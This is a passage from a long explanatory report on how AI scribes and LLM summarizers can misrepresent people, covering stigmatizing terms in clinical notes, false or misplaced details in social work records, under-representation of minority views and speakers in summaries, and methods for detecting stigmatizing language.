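| "believes" | 481 | 619 |
| "failure" | 444 | 196 |
| "uncontrolled" | 333 | 96 |
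| "unsure" | 252 | 474 |
| "refused" | 109 | 12 |
| "challenging" | 59 | 175 |

Editing raised the number of listed terms from 19,877 to 23,116. "States" rose from 360 uses to 1,674, and "apparently" from at most 38 to 1,148. These two words account for about three quarters of the increase. "States" is a routine reporting verb, which Recasens and colleagues found to be usually neutral. "Apparently" more often expresses doubt, as in the note about the cancer patient whose oxycodone was "apparently stolen", but a clinician may also use it to mark something she could not check. Zhou and colleagues did not analyze the edits by clinician, so a few clinicians who favor the word could have produced many of the 853 additions.

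Clinicians rarely added the most openly discrediting terms. They added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" and "nonadherence" 12 times each, and "poor historian" 11 times. They also removed "drunk" 13 times and "skeptical" 12 times. Zhou and colleagues see a pattern of clinicians deleting unflattering descriptions of a patient's personality and adding judgments of the patient's behavior, but counts this small are weak evidence for it.

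### What the word list misses

The word "control" made up more than a third of the listed terms in the AI drafts. In medical notes, it usually appears in inoffensive phrases such as "blood sugar control" or "birth control". "Failure" is often part of "heart failure", as in the study by Himmelstein and colleagues. The list also includes "non-alcoholic", which appeared 38 times, presumably in the name of a liver disease. The 21.4 percent therefore includes many harmless sentences.

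A word list also misses slant expressed in ordinary words. The draft in the invented example, "Patient stopped medication two weeks ago", would pass even though it leaves out why the patient stopped. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they counted terms and could not detect stigma that depends on context. Their figure could thus overstate how common stigmatizing words are and understate how common unfair notes are.

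Zhou and colleagues did not compare AI drafts with notes that doctors wrote without AI, so their study does not show that the software is less judgmental than doctors. The edited sections started from the AI drafts and were only four words longer on average (209 compared with 205), so much of the wording in a signed note may still come from the software. Zhou and colleagues also count a doctor as introducing a stigmatizing term if she adds from the old chart that the patient has heart failure, even though she is only supplying a fact that nobody mentioned aloud.

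A fair comparison would need notes that the same doctors wrote without a scribe, ideally for patients assigned at random. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing records from before and after a clinic adopts a scribe.

The study also excluded 32,034 pairs in which the clinician's final section was empty, about a third of the original set. Clinicians could choose which sections to use, so they probably never wanted some of these drafts. But if a clinician deleted an entire section because its wording was offensive, the study would not count that as a removal.

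Without transcripts, the study also can't show where a term came from. If a patient said she was unsure when her pain began, the word "unsure" accurately records what she said. Clinicians removed that word 474 times, and they may have been removing a slight against the patient or making patients sound more certain than they were.

### False and misplaced details in social work records

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies the social effects of AI, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a report on these tools in social work. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

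The most serious error the researchers heard about was a record that mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts. Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the report, said in the CELCIS webinar that the conversation had never touched on the subject, so the software could not simply have mistaken a social worker's question about it for an answer. The social worker deleted the passage before the document reached the authority's system, although CARE describes such warnings as appearing in official records.

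Other records were accurate but emphasized the wrong things. One social worker wanted a document to explain that a child was distressed by her parents' intense arguments, but the tool wrote about the weather or somebody's pets instead. Such details may be true and still push out what the child most needed someone to know. Critics of medical scribes fear the opposite, that the tool will record the problem and leave out the small talk.

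The wording could also be wrong for the child. Social workers now try to write about people in plain, respectful language, partly because those people may one day read their files. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a British legal advice organization, the report found that AI text was more formal and clinical than this, and less centered on the person. One social worker told the researchers that the way her tool referred to children was "horrific", and that she spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes such language to the models' training text.

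Social workers are supposed to catch all of this before they file a record. Some checked every line, and a few of those saved no time as a result. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the system. None of the social workers thought AI errors remained in their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work. At least some were probably overconfident about their own checking.

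Parker, who works at the institute, adds that a persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a false statement. A social worker who checks one woman's record doesn't see how the same model would have described a man.

Interviews like these can show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. The authorities could have measured the error rate, but most of them evaluated the tools by the hours they saved. The error rate matters beyond social work because family courts rely on social workers' documents. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of those documents.

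### A typist or another clinician in the room

Morgan, the service director in Dumfries and Galloway, calls his council's tool a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in. He says staff don't ask it to analyze anything, but he also says it produces a list of actions after an hour's meeting between a social worker and her supervisor. To make that list, the tool has to separate what they agreed to do from what they only discussed, which a Dictaphone can't do.

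Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods study medicine from a humanities perspective. In a 2026 *Lancet* article, they call AI scribes "narrative technologies" because the scribes select, filter, summarize and rephrase what people say. According to Durham University, where Woods works, they compare a scribe to "another clinician in the room" who exercises judgment and brings assumptions, rather than to a stenographer. They worry that the scribes' notes will favor standard biomedical facts over a patient's emotions, uncertainty, circumstances and own explanation of her illness.

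The comparison fits the drafting step well but the transcript less so, because speech recognition does roughly what a stenographer does. A clinician in the room can also see the patient's face, and a colleague can later ask her why she left something out. Ursin and Salloch make a similar point when they call scribes epistemic agents.

Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on how health services are adopting AI scribes. According to Medical Economics, they found that AI notes leave out the patient's narrative, values, experience of illness and concerns. The notes also omit the chat at the start of a visit, from which a doctor can learn a lot. Transcripts don't record silence, which may signal discomfort. Speech recognition often drops or garbles sounds such as "um" and "hmm", which can show that a patient is unsure.

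In a statement from the University of Edinburgh, Seuren warns of "real risks that the patients' stories are lost". But only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the reviewers acknowledge that their account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate these tools, fairly describes the loss of narrative as a plausible hypothesis that researchers should test, not an established harm. The experiments with life stories and rewrites make that hypothesis more plausible, but neither task is the same as drafting a medical note.

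Before AI scribes existed, doctors and nurses also left out much of what patients told them. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home care in which nurses did not record about half of the problems they discussed with patients. A scribe that captures the whole conversation could include more of these problems. AI notes do tend to be longer than clinicians' own, but they may still omit the patient's concerns. Seuren and colleagues say research has yet to establish how scribes compare with existing ways of writing notes.

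Patients may also say less when an AI scribe is in use. Ostherr and her co-authors worry that people who sense a tool reshaping their story will hold parts of it back, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* In a poll for Healthwatch England, 48 percent of adults were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23 percent were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse.

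### Accents, dialects and speech impairments

*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tested whether a scribe makes more errors with some accents than others, and found no statistically significant difference for either the patient's accent or the doctor's. The study simulated consultations in five scenarios, using checked transcripts to generate speech in seven accents, including a synthetic reference voice. It paired every doctor's accent with every patient's and compared the scribe's notes with the transcripts. Omissions were the most common error, and inaccuracies and hallucinations were rare.

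This result is reassuring about pronunciation, at least for one scribe under good conditions. It does not cover dialect, because every voice read the same words and someone who speaks a dialect may also use different vocabulary and grammar. The simulation also lacked much of what makes real speech difficult for a scribe, such as a television in the background or a daughter who answers for her father.

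The same researchers had actors play patients with five personality types. The median number of errors was 3.5 for extraverted patients and 1.5 for conscientious ones. Errors did not differ significantly between personality types either, but this test was much weaker. It had only four scenarios for each type, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The test for speech impairments used public recordings and measured only how many words the software recognized. Recognition was nearly perfect for speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It was much worse for speakers with a phonological impairment, who replace or leave out certain speech sounds, such as saying "tat" for "cat". If a clinic tested its scribe on people with speech impairments as one group, good results for some speakers could hide bad results for others.

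Studies of real patients are less encouraging. Topaz and colleagues cite their earlier finding that when nurses talked with patients at home, speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Kuhn notes that this research tested speech recognition alone, not complete scribes, so it doesn't show how many of the extra errors would have reached a note. An LLM might repair many of them. But when it fills in a garbled sentence from context, it may substitute what patients usually say for what this patient said, and the result would read so smoothly that nobody would check it.

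Evidence about other groups is mostly anecdotal. Some social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute had seen tools make mistakes with accents and dialects. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in health care and says errors are more likely when several people are talking, or when a patient has a complicated history or speaks little English. Kuhn notes that researchers have not yet measured how well scribes work in all such cases, including those involving interpreters or slurred speech. These patients may also find it hardest to read a note and dispute it.

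### More attention during the visit

Many clinicians who use scribes say that they listen better. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they felt more present with children and families because they no longer had to take notes or look at a laptop. Healthwatch England reports that a study of nine NHS services in London found that scribes increased interaction between doctors and patients, even though appointments were shorter. For a patient whose doctor usually looks at a screen, this could matter more than a better note. A doctor who is watching the patient may also notice a wince that the microphone misses, and can describe it aloud so that it enters the record.

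Patients have noticed less of a change. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one American medical group, patient satisfaction stayed the same. Patients of the doctors who used the scribe most gave slightly higher ratings for "provider listened to me", but the increase was not statistically significant.

The time savings are also smaller than many people expected. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Medical Economics that some of the time saved goes into human contact with patients. Swindon's savings were much larger, perhaps because a social care assessment takes hours to write up and a clinic note takes minutes.

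Parker thinks the tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than those an overstretched social worker would write. Morgan believes they already do in Dumfries and Galloway, and that people who ask to see their childhood files will find more of their early lives in them. But it will be years before many of those people can say whether they agree with how the records describe them.

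Better listening helps the patient during the visit, but the next doctor has only the note. Listening improves the note only if the clinician remembers what she heard and uses it to correct the draft. Wachter says that typing notes used to remind him of questions he had forgotten to ask, and that nobody stays fully attentive when checking a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Seuren and colleagues found anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognize their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Such a clinician could check the draft only against the transcript or recording, if the vendor has kept them.

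## Whose views survive when many people are summarized together?

A clinic note may misdescribe a patient, but a summary of a debate, a public consultation or hundreds of product reviews can leave a person out entirely, and a reader would not know that she had said anything. Governments already use AI to analyse such material. Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and developed an AI tool with the Alan Turing Institute to sort the free-text responses by theme, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*.

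### Two ways to divide the space

Suppose a council asks about closing a street to cars and receives 80 comments from drivers and 20 from cyclists. A summarizer condenses them to ten statements. Equal representation would give each group five statements, while proportional representation would give drivers eight and cyclists two, matching their shares of the comments.

Under the proportional rule, every comment has a 1 in 10 chance of a place. Under the equal rule, a cyclist's comment has a 1 in 4 chance and a driver's comment has a 1 in 16 chance.

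Equal representation stops a large group from crowding out a small one, which suits a council that wants to hear each side's arguments. But it also makes a lopsided response look like an even split, which misleads a council trying to learn how many people hold each view. The result also depends on who draws the group boundaries. If the council counts commuting and leisure cyclists separately and there is only one other group, cyclists get two thirds of the space.

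Proportional representation preserves the balance of the responses, but it can erase very small groups. If three of the 100 comments came from wheelchair users, their share of ten statements would be 0.3, which rounds to zero. The rule also preserves any imbalance in who responded. Drivers may have sent 80 of the comments only because a motoring club gave its members a template.

Neither rule depends on what a comment says. Suppose one of the drivers is a paramedic who points out that the closure would block a hospital's ambulance entrance. Her comment may matter more than the other 99. If the summarizer picked comments at random within each group, it would drop hers nine times in ten under the proportional rule and 15 times in 16 under the equal one.

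### Tweets and product reviews

Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, were among the first to apply these rules to text. They ran eight extractive programs, all simpler than current LLMs, on three collections of tweets and had each program pick 50. One collection held 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62 percent of them by women. Women had mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath, that men had not. A summary could give women 62 percent of the space and still leave out those side effects.

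The programs picked between 27 and 35 tweets by women for their 50-tweet summaries, and a proportional share would have been 31. Dash and colleagues mark seven of the eight summaries as not proportional. But the number of tweets by women in a random draw of 50 would differ from 31 by four or more about three times in ten, so these results don't show that the programs favored either sex.

The gaps were wider in 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement, 56 percent of which were by women. One program chose 34 tweets by women and another chose 20. Most of the women's tweets supported the movement and many of the men's criticized its effects, so what a reader would learn about the public reaction depended on the program. Textual quality is unlikely to explain the gaps, because it was similar in the men's and women's tweets.

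A designer can enforce a quota on an extractive summary fairly easily. In *Fair Summarization*, Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) told GPT-3.5 to pick the same number of tweets from each of two dialect groups, and had it try again whenever it failed. It needed 1.6 repetitions on average. Each group had written 30 tweets, so they did not have to choose between equal and proportional representation.

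LLMs usually restate comments in new words, so nobody can simply count whose comments remain. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how much of each summary matched each group's text. They tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on six datasets: tweets about Claritin and the 2016 US election, Yelp and Amazon reviews, Supreme Court arguments, and public debates.

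One of their measures is the Binary Unfair Rate. Let *pₓ(v)* be group *v*'s share of the source and *p_y(v)* its share of the summary. A summary is unfair if, for at least one group,

*p_y(v)* < τ · *pₓ(v)*

The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.8, so each group's share of the summary must be at least 80 percent of its share of the original text. The Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries that fail this test. In the street example, drivers need at least 64 percent of the summary and cyclists at least 16 percent. An eight-to-two split therefore passes, but a five-to-five split fails because it gives drivers only 50 percent.

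GPT-4 fell short for at least one group in 39 percent of the Yelp summaries, 75 percent of the Amazon ones and 97 percent of the Supreme Court ones. These rates partly reflect the number of groups, since each extra group is another chance for one to fall short. Yelp reviews were divided into three groups by sentiment, Amazon reviews into five by star rating, and court arguments into as many as ten by speaker. GPT-4's average shortfall per group was only 4 to 10 percentage points.

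Human-written summaries failed the fairness test too. When the researchers matched single words, the human summaries failed 95 percent of the time on Amazon reviews and 68 percent on Yelp, compared with 68 and 21 percent for GPT-3.5. With another way of matching the texts, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the humans on both, so it is unclear whether the human summaries were less fair than GPT-3.5's.

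Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's failure rate on election tweets from 73 to 67 percent and barely changed it on Yelp reviews. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had more success with prompts that frame the task in terms of frequencies, particularly with larger models. But in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, mid-sized models often preserved the proportions of the source better than the largest ones.

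### What readers count as fair

All of these tests group people by gender, party or rating, but someone who reads a summary usually sees only opinions. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, asked six annotators to read 50 tweets about the 2016 election and 50 about #MeToo, without telling them who wrote the tweets. The annotators then judged 15-tweet summaries in which the researchers had varied the mix of authors.

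For the election tweets, the annotators' judgments followed the balance between the parties. Most called a summary very unfair if it leaned heavily toward either side. For the #MeToo tweets, their judgments had no relation to the number of tweets by men and women. They mostly said they had looked at whether the summary represented the various opinions fairly. This makes sense because a tweet attacking Hillary Clinton reveals its author's politics, but a tweet about harassment may not reveal its author's gender.

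ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap, predicted these judgments poorly. It gave similar scores to a summary with six tweets for each party and one with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones. Shandilya and colleagues proposed listing the distinct opinions in the source, having people rate how well a summary represents each one, and measuring how unequal the ratings are. This score correlated strongly with the share of annotators who found a summary very unfair (0.74 to 0.94). But the same six people made both sets of judgments, and each correlation rests on only six to eight summaries.

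### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate

A summary of a parliamentary debate should attribute views to the right speakers as well as include them, because voters hold individual members to account. Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate about office spending to show why ordinary scores don't capture whether the attribution is right. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. The table shows how BERTScore rates four summaries when it compares the whole text and when it compares each speaker's words with what the summary attributes to him.

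| Summary | Whole text | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swaps John's and Paul's positions | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Leaves Ringo out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases accurately | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-text score ranks the accurate paraphrase last. The second method ranks it only slightly above the two bad summaries, so a low score for a real speaker may partly reflect rewording.

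The researchers applied the second method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. They chose that period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its debates. Five models summarized each debate: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and the smaller open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Another model, Qwen3, then read only the summaries and wrote down what each speaker had apparently said. Three experts checked a sample of 30 of these extractions and judged 96 percent accurate.

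Speaking order had the largest effect. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed only a slight preference for early speakers. Language models often make less use of material from the middle of a long text, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle".

Asking the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect. Cunningham and colleagues had more success by splitting up the task. The model first summarized every speech separately under fixed headings, including position, arguments and proposals. It then summarized all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and combined the results. The next table gives the scores that their published regression predicts for the first, middle and last speaker.

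| Model | Direct summary (first / middle / last) | Split into steps (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

The remedy made the summaries represent speakers more evenly, but partly by representing the favored ones less well. With Haiku, the first speaker lost more than the middle speaker gained. Gemma's summaries became almost perfectly even but still conveyed very little of what anyone had said.

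Language also mattered, though less than speaking order. The Claude models represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, and splitting up the task did not clearly help. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so their own translation can't be the whole cause. The Parliament often translated through an intermediate language, which may have lost some of the meaning. The scoring also relied on an embedding model that may handle less common languages badly, and few speeches were in those languages.

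The Claude summaries represented left-of-center parties better than others, as did Phi-4's once the task was split up. This was mainly inclusion bias, meaning that the summaries kept more of what left-of-center members said. The models did not noticeably invent more content for their opponents. The comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for the subject or length of the speeches, which may also differ between parties.

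### Minority opinions in consultations

A consultation, unlike a parliament, may reveal little about the people taking part, so Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified minorities by their opinions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether most Americans would disagree with them. A range of models then summarized each set. To score so many summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 sets of human judgments to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

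Every model scored lower on representing people who thought they were in the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions that were unlike the others, and most models represented these less well, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. When they picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

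The two methods found largely different people. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed on tariffs, which many others had also said. Another person did not feel in the minority but gave the unusual opinion that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

The gaps could partly come from the scoring. The trained model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with human ones, and the model may be worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary than common ones. Some omissions are also reasonable. A policymaker loses little if a summary leaves out an unusual experience such as using AI to ferment kombucha.

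The experiment in this research found no meaningful effect of comment order on summaries, although the paper's introduction mentions such a bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the paper as evidence that order also affects summaries. The experiment's result differs from the parliamentary one, perhaps because the opinions were much shorter than speeches and the summaries didn't need to attribute them to anyone.

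Voting theory offers ways to protect minorities without first sorting people into groups. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) recommends such rules to avoid erasing minority views, and points out that participants usually can't see which kind of opinion an algorithm favors. Under one well-known rule, justified representation, if ten statements are chosen to represent 100 people, any ten people who all support the same statement must include at least one who supports a chosen statement. This would protect ten wheelchair users who agreed, but not the paramedic, who is the only person to mention the ambulance entrance.

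A model can also identify a person's position correctly but miss her argument. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four were over 90 percent accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 percent of comments and gave three or four different answers for 78 percent.

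One convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would force shops to display perishable food that would spoil. Gemini labeled the comment "inventory waste", while the other models labeled it as a burden on small shops or small businesses. Both readings are reasonable, but an official who saw only the second might never learn that the worker was worried about food spoiling.

When the researchers gave the models 17 categories that experts had written, full agreement rose to 30 percent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid the disagreement without resolving it. Some of the original disagreement may have been trivial, but the models were still unreliable with the list, matching human labels for the main argument only 41 to 70 percent of the time. The researchers suggest comparing several models and having people read the comments on which the models differ. That would help with comments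 that make several points, but it could miss the paramedic's comment if every model filed it under "traffic".

MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes an English pilot that made the work around 90 percent more efficient. One participating authority let respondents opt out of AI summaries, and about 5 percent did so in its latest consultation. Staff analyzed those responses by hand, so the people who opted out were the most certain to have a human reader.

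## How can one test whether a summary is fair to the person it describes?

The English authority that let people opt out of AI summaries can easily count the hours it saved, but it would find it harder to show that the summaries were fair to the 95 percent of respondents who didn't opt out. A fair summary has to be accurate, but it also has to keep the person's reasons, avoid doubt and blame that the evidence doesn't support, and describe her as it would describe anyone else in her position. Each of the usual tests checks only some of these requirements.

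| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed words, such as "noncompliant" | Context, unlisted wording, omissions | Whoever compiled the list |
| Trained classifier | Wording similar to labeled examples | Kinds of slant nobody labeled, omissions | The people who labeled the examples |
| LLM judge | Any fault a prompt can describe | Slant that the judge shares | The prompt's writer and the judge's training text |
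| Faithfulness score | Statements the source does not support | Omissions, order, tone | The source, even if it is slanted |
| Counterfactual audit | Differences caused by an attribute such as gender | Faults that affect everyone equally | The auditor who picks the attributes |
| Expert rating | Errors that matter to professional decisions | Wording that the profession considers normal | The professionals |
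| Note-quality scale, such as PDQI-9 | Inaccurate, incomplete or disorganized notes | Doubt, blame, the patient's own view | The scale's designers and the raters |
| Review by the person described | Wrong emphasis, missing reasons, terms she rejects | Anything she forgets or can't know, such as how others fared | The speaker |

### Training software to find stigmatizing language

A word list is the simplest way to detect unfair wording, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. In *CARE-SD*, Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024) started with 18 stigmatizing labels, such as "junkie", and six expressions of doubt. They used software to suggest similar terms, discarded the irrelevant ones and ended up with 127 labels and 58 expressions of doubt. They dropped "aggressive", "unreliable" and "unsure" because in intensive-care notes these words mostly described illnesses or clinical situations.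 That prevents many false alarms, but the list may now miss cases where a doctor calls a patient unreliable.

A classifier learns from labeled examples and can take context into account. Researchers usually score one by its F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of its flags that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of stigmatizing texts it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best classifiers that Walker and colleagues trained to detect stigmatizing language had a macro F1 of 0.84 for doubt markers and 0.79 for labels. They did worse on quotation marks that signal disbelief. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for stigmatizing texts and the F1 for all other texts, and a perfect detector scores 1.

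Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, tested whether a small Llama 3 model could detect stigmatizing language about drug or alcohol use in intensive-care notes. About half of the notes in the test contained such language, and the full collection had 77,104 notes. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.89 with guidelines in its prompt and 0.97 after training on labeled notes, compared with 0.68 for a keyword search.

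This comparison overstates the model's advantage over keyword search. The researchers searched for notes containing listed terms and labeled 38,552 of the 42,641 results as stigmatizing. They counted a sample of notes without any listed term as free of stigma. By those figures, flagging every note the first search returned would match about 95 percent of the labels. The keyword search used for comparison may have done worse because it checked one word at a time, whereas the most common terms were phrases such as "alcohol abuse". A better test used only notes that contained listed terms, so the models had to judge the context. On that test, the trained model scored 0.90 and the prompted one 0.69.

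Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tested how well models detect such language with few or no labeled examples. Their 5,043 sentences came from hospital discharge summaries. Each contained a suspicious term, and 64 percent were stigmatizing, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.78. Five models given only a bare question averaged 0.75. When the prompt pointed to the suspicious word and described five kinds of stigmatizing language, the average rose to 0.84. The best model with 32 labeled examples reached 0.90, close to the 0.93 of an older type of model trained on 3,543 sentences. A hospital could therefore build a detector without labeling thousands of sentences, though it would still need enough labeled text to test it.

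### When most flags are wrong

About 46 percent of the notes in the main test by Sethi and colleagues were stigmatizing, as were 64 percent of the sentences Chen and colleagues used. In real records the share is usually much smaller, so a flagged passage is much less likely to actually be stigmatizing.

Suppose that 5 percent of sentences are stigmatizing. A detector has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the stigmatizing sentences, and 90 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 90 percent of the others. In 1,000 sentences:

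- 50 are stigmatizing, and the detector flags 45 of them.
- 950 are not, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- Of the 140 flags, 45 are right, or about 32 percent.

For a sensitivity *s*, a specificity *c* and a share *p* of stigmatizing sentences, the general formula is

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

In this example, perfect sensitivity would raise precision to only 34 percent, while a specificity of 99 percent would raise it to 83 percent, because most of the errors come from the large number of harmless sentences.

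Sethi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their trained model on 288,130 notes from another hospital system. Their labeling process had marked only 0.72 percent of these notes as stigmatizing. The model's macro F1 was 0.98 on a balanced sample of the notes but 0.76 on the full set. The F1 for ordinary notes must have stayed close to 1, so the F1 for stigmatizing notes fell to about 0.52. If the model still caught nearly all the stigmatizing notes, only about 36 percent of its flags were correct, even though it wrongly flagged little more than 1 percent of ordinary notes.

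The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) had two small Llama models check 3,643 hospital notes for stigmatizing language. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and whether the prompt included six labeled examples. The table shows the results at the lowest temperature. The last column applies the formula to their counts, assuming that 5 percent of notes are stigmatizing.

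| Model and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy in the study | Flags that would be right at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, with examples | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% | 9% |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% | 32% |
| 3 billion parameters, with examples | 28.9% | 94.2% | 62.3% | 21% |
| 3 billion parameters, no examples | 2.0% | 99.7% | 51.9% | 24% |

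The larger model missed most stigmatizing notes until it was given six examples, and then it flagged more than half of the ordinary ones. The false alarms included ordinary medical descriptions, such as controlled diabetes. The most accurate setting in the study would be the least precise in a hospital where stigmatizing notes are rare. Changing the temperature made much less difference than adding examples. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but a hospital would still have to test its own prompt on its own notes.

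An imprecise detector can still estimate how common stigmatizing language is if its error rates are known. In the first example, it flags 14 percent of sentences, so the true share is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent. This correction fails when error rates differ between groups. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one trained model's false positive rate for a racial group differed from the median group's by 4.3 percentage points. Himmelstein and colleagues found a gap in stigmatizing language of only 0.67 points between notes about Black and White patients, so an uneven detector could create or hide a gap of that size. The unevenness would be smaller across whole records, where most sentences contain no suspicious term. Prompted models were also more even than trained ones.

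### A clean word count and a missing fact

A summary can score better on a count of doubting words because it leaves out part of what the person said. In the landlord's version of the tenant's statement, she "claims to have telephoned him about the boiler". A summarizer that deletes this sentence removes the doubting verb "claims", along with any mention of her calls. The resulting summary would get the same score on a word-list check as one that said "she telephoned him about the boiler". A classifier that reads only the summary can't detect the omission either, because the summary has no wording about the calls to classify.

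To find an omission, somebody has to go through the source and look for what is missing from the summary. Faithfulness scores measure only whether the source supports the summary's claims, so they don't detect omissions.

Even that check requires the original conversation, not just a correct set of facts. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared completed intake forms with interview transcripts and found answers to questions that nobody had raised. The LLM gave such answers 2.5 times as often per session as clinicians did. All of these answers stated that the person lacked some characteristic, and 95 percent of the LLM's were correct, so checking the forms against the person's known history would have caught few of them. The study covered only six clinician sessions and ten LLM runs, but the problem matters to patients. If a form says "no history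 of self-harm," the next clinician has less reason to ask about it, even though the patient may have been waiting for someone to ask.

### What PDQI-9 leaves out

Researchers often grade AI scribes' notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. According to *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a rater scores a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. The total runs from 9 to 45.

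None of these criteria directly concerns doubt, blame or respect. The signed note about the man whose daughter was in the hospital, "Nonadherent with medication for two weeks", could score well for accuracy and brevity. Thoroughness comes closest, because *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a thorough note as covering "all of the issues of importance to the patient". But a rater can only guess what those issues were unless somebody asks the patient.

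A total score also lets good organization make up for leaving out a patient's worry. In that study's comparison of 18 pairs of notes, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, and the AI notes' largest advantage was in organization. But HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports that when 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five standardized cases, the AI notes scored lower. Neither result shows which notes the patients would have considered fair.

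*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts PDQI-9 to LLM summaries of medical records and adds a yes-or-no item on stigmatizing language. The nine-person panel that designed the instrument had three physicians, two software developers, two data scientists, a computer scientist and a quality improvement specialist, but no patient representative.

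Physicians tested the new scale on 200 patients' summaries. For 87 percent of the summaries, they agreed unanimously about whether stigmatizing language was present, compared with only 61 percent of the original notes. Agreement on the summaries may be high simply because most of them contained nothing that looked stigmatizing. For the other items, the reported reliability of 0.87 is for the raters' averaged scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much individual raters agree beyond chance, was 0.58. A clinic that relies on one rater should expect the lower consistency.

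### Models that grade summaries

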